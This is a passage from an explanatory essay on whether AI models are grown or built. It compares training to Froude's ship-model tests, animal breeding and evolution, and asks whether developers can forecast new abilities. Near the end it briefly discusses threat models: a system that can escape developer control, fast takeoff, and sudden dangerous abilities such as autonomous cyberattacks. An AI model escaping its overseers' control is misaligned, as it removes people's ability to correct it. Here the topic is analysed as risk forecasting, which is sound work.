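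In a later comment, Pope argues that this kind of optimization gives people more control than optimization that treats the system as a black box, even if they don't know how the system works inside. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction unless governments intervene, partly agrees. MIRI's *The Problem* describes deep learning as "much less random than natural selection". It adds that, importantly, both find simple solutions that barely work and then build on them.

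In Simonton's terms, the calculations in gradient descent provide excellent prior knowledge of whether a small adjustment to the model will reduce its loss on the text it is processing, but a developer can learn almost nothing from them about the model's future abilities, such as whether it will be able to find flaws in software.

### Froude's ship models

Engineers also extrapolate from small trials without a complete theory. In the 1870s, the British engineer William Froude wanted to predict the water resistance of ships that hadn't been built yet. Nobody could calculate this from the laws of physics, so he towed scale models through a long tank and measured the force.

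Friction and wave resistance grow at different rates with size, so Froude had to treat them separately. He estimated the model's friction by towing flat planks and subtracted it from the model's total resistance. The remainder was mainly the resistance from making waves. If the ship and the model travel at speeds proportional to the square roots of their lengths, they make waves of the same shape, and this part of the resistance grows with the cube of length. Froude scaled it up and then added an estimate of the full-size ship's friction.

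Suppose a ship is 100 metres long and travels at 10 metres per second. A 4-metre scale model is 25 times shorter, so it has to travel at a fifth of the speed, or 2 metres per second. If the model meets 30 newtons of resistance and 20 of them are friction, the other 10 scale up to 10 × 25³, or about 156,000 newtons, for the ship. If the ship's friction adds 160,000 newtons, its total resistance is about 316,000. Multiplying all 30 newtons by 25³ would give about 469,000, almost 50 percent too high.

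The Royal Navy let Froude check his method by towing a real ship, HMS *Greyhound*, and measuring the force on the tow rope. The result agreed well with his predictions from a scale model. Shipbuilders could then compare model hulls in a tank and build only the best design.

Froude's procedure is very close to what AI developers do. The Chinchilla formula also splits the loss into parts that shrink at different rates, and developers also use small trials to choose a design for a large model. If Froude was doing engineering, AI developers could be too, even if they don't fully understand the curves they fit.

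However, Froude knew more about why his rule worked. Gravity governs waves of all sizes in the same way, so he had a physical reason to expect the ship's waves to have the same shape as the model's. Developers estimate the exponents in a scaling law from data, and a new training recipe can change them. Because developers don't know why the exponents have the values they do, they can't easily predict when a scaling law will stop working.

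#### A fault that the towing tank missed

Shipbuilders were sometimes surprised despite their knowledge of physics. In the 1890s, some very fast ships fell short of their expected speed because their propellers lost thrust. The blades lowered the water pressure so much that the water turned to vapour, an effect known as cavitation.

An ordinary towing tank gives little warning of this. In the example above, the changes in pressure around the model ship are 25 times smaller than around the real one, but the air pressure on the water is the same in the tank as at sea. The model's propeller therefore never brings the water close to forming vapour, even if the engineer scales its speed carefully.

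Charles Parsons, who was developing the steam-turbine ship *Turbinia*, reproduced the fault in a small tank where he could lower the air pressure and watch bubbles form around a model propeller. He then redesigned the ship's propellers. So engineers using scale models can also run into an abrupt change that their trend did not predict, but they can often find its cause and design a small test that reveals it.

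AI developers can also sometimes trace a fault to its cause and fix it. DeepSeek found that its training was unstable because some layers amplified a signal, and it restricted those layers to prevent this. But that fault was in the architecture, which DeepSeek's engineers had designed. The cause of a surprising ability or a wrong answer is much harder to find, because it lies in the learned parameters.

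### Whether developers grow or build their models

Many people describe AI models as grown rather than built. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, argue this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* compares the process to gardening, in which a gardener can grow a plant with water, soil and sunlight while knowing little about DNA or photosynthesis.

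On the book's website, in *Why does gradient descent matter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when people demand a new ability from an AI, they get "a mostly-working answer stumbled over by a simple optimizer". They describe the optimizer as working by trial and error, which understates how well gradient descent is guided. But their main point, that no engineer chose the solution for a reason, is true however efficiently the optimizer found it.

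They also distinguish knowledge of the growing process from knowledge of the AI itself, writing that experts know a great deal about how to produce a more capable model and very little about its inner workings. Loss forecasts belong to knowledge of the process. A farmer can likewise predict a wheat harvest from rainfall and fertilizer without knowing what any particular gene does.

Both opponents and developers of such systems have expressed this view. In a 2025 essay on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, Amodei wrote that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". He compared training to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, where people set the conditions but can't predict the exact structure that results. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning, as saying that designing the learning algorithm was "a bit like designing the principle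 of evolution".

#### Specifications

Engineers usually begin with a specification. If a bridge must carry 40 tonnes, they select beams that will carry that load. In pre-training, a developer specifies that the model should predict text well, and its abilities come as by-products. Nobody at OpenAI specified that GPT-4 should improve much more on the bar exam than on literary essays.

Reinforcement learning is closer to working from a specification, because the developer chooses the problems and the scoring method. But the developer specifies only what the model should achieve, not how, and training on one subject can have unplanned effects on other abilities.

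#### Tracing faults

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, they write that its builders could have explained what every number in the program meant and predicted with some confidence how changing one would change its play. No one can do this for a large language model.

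They also describe an exception. Many models used to answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, studied an 8-billion-parameter model and found that some of the parts most active during this mistake were associated with dates, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Bible verses. In a date or a verse number, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity linked to dates and verses, the model answered correctly.

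This is the same kind of work Parsons did on his propellers, so engineers can at least sometimes trace a language model's mistake to a cause. But as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, it took great ingenuity to correct a mistake that would be trivial to fix in a five-line program. The researchers also started from a mistake that people had already noticed, whereas predicting an ability before training would require a developer to understand parts of a model that doesn't exist yet.

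According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), AI companies don't dispute that they can't explain why their models act as they do. They reply that people can tame or trust a technology without fully understanding it. The Davis wing partly supports this argument, but Consolidated wanted only efficient lift from the wing and could measure it directly in a wind tunnel. A language model does thousands of things, including some its developer has not thought to test.

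#### Cookery, farming and breeding

In the comments on *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, one commenter compares machine learning to ancient cooking and medicine rather than modern chemistry. Another objects that a field is not unscientific just because its subject is inelegant. The reply is that the field cannot predict or explain, even inelegantly, how particular systems do what they do.

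That reply is right about explanation but too harsh about prediction, since ancient cooks had nothing like Marin's forecast of loss. MIRI also overstates the problem when it writes that AI laboratories have "little ability to predict the capabilities of the next generation of systems". Bhagia and colleagues predicted a model's MMLU score to within a point from runs that used less than a hundredth of that model's compute. MIRI's statement is much more accurate for abilities that small models don't show at all.

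Animal breeding may be a closer comparison than either evolution or bridge-building. Breeders don't design genes, but they choose which animals will have offspring, and they can predict the average result with a simple formula:

R = h²S

S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, R is how far their offspring will exceed it, and h² is the heritability, the share of the variation between animals that passes to their offspring. If a farmer breeds from cattle that give 1,000 litres more milk than average and the heritability is 0.3, their daughters should give about 300 litres more than average.

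Breeders used a formula to predict traits such as milk yield long before anyone could read a cow's genes. This is real foresight, and breeders act on it in advance, which evolution can't do. But the formula can't predict a trait they did not measure, and they can't specify a new organ and expect to get it. AI developers have so far shown much the same kind of foresight, although they can predict loss far more precisely than a breeder can predict milk yield.

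### What each comparison implies for sudden jumps

If training is like Lenski's experiment, a model may acquire an important ability without warning even when the overall trend is smooth, and another model trained in the same way may not acquire it. Developers would then need to test for dangerous abilities during and after training, however well they had forecast the loss.

If training is more like shipbuilding, surprises should mostly come when a developer goes beyond the conditions it has tested, as with cavitation. Small experiments could reveal many of them if someone knew what to look for. MIRI is pessimistic about this for AI that surpasses humans, because it thinks many of the important problems don't appear in weaker systems. It argues that developers now make AI work by trying many approaches until one succeeds, and that they may not get a second attempt with a system that can escape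 their control.

Pope expects less abrupt changes, but he doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. He thinks one could happen if AI systems sped up AI research until they contributed more than people do, or if they gathered their own training data in a subject such as bioengineering much faster than human scientists can. He thinks both would be easier to manage than a sharp left turn, partly because researchers can study early versions of them in existing systems. A scaling law for a single recipe wouldn't capture either one, because it describes one training run and doesn't include the resulting model's effect on the next run.

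In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use nuclear fission to show that a gradual change can have an abrupt effect. A chain reaction grows if each neutron produces more than one new neutron on average, and dies away if each produces fewer. Starting from a million neutrons, a thousand rounds leave about 43 if the average is 0.99 and about 21 billion if it is 1.01.

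Fission also shows that people can sometimes predict a threshold. When Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942, they measured the neutrons as they added layers of graphite and uranium. They used the trend to predict roughly how many layers the reaction would need to sustain itself. They could do this because they knew from physics that each fission had to cause an average of one more. Developers can forecast a model's loss precisely, but they have no theory for working out the loss at which a model will gain a particular capability, such as running a cyberattack on its own.

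A smooth loss curve can't settle whether models gain abilities suddenly or gradually, because sudden gains can also produce a smooth curve, as they do in Michaud and colleagues' model of learning. A registered forecast of a particular ability, made from small models that don't yet have it, would be much better evidence, because people who expect sudden jumps would expect the forecast to fail.
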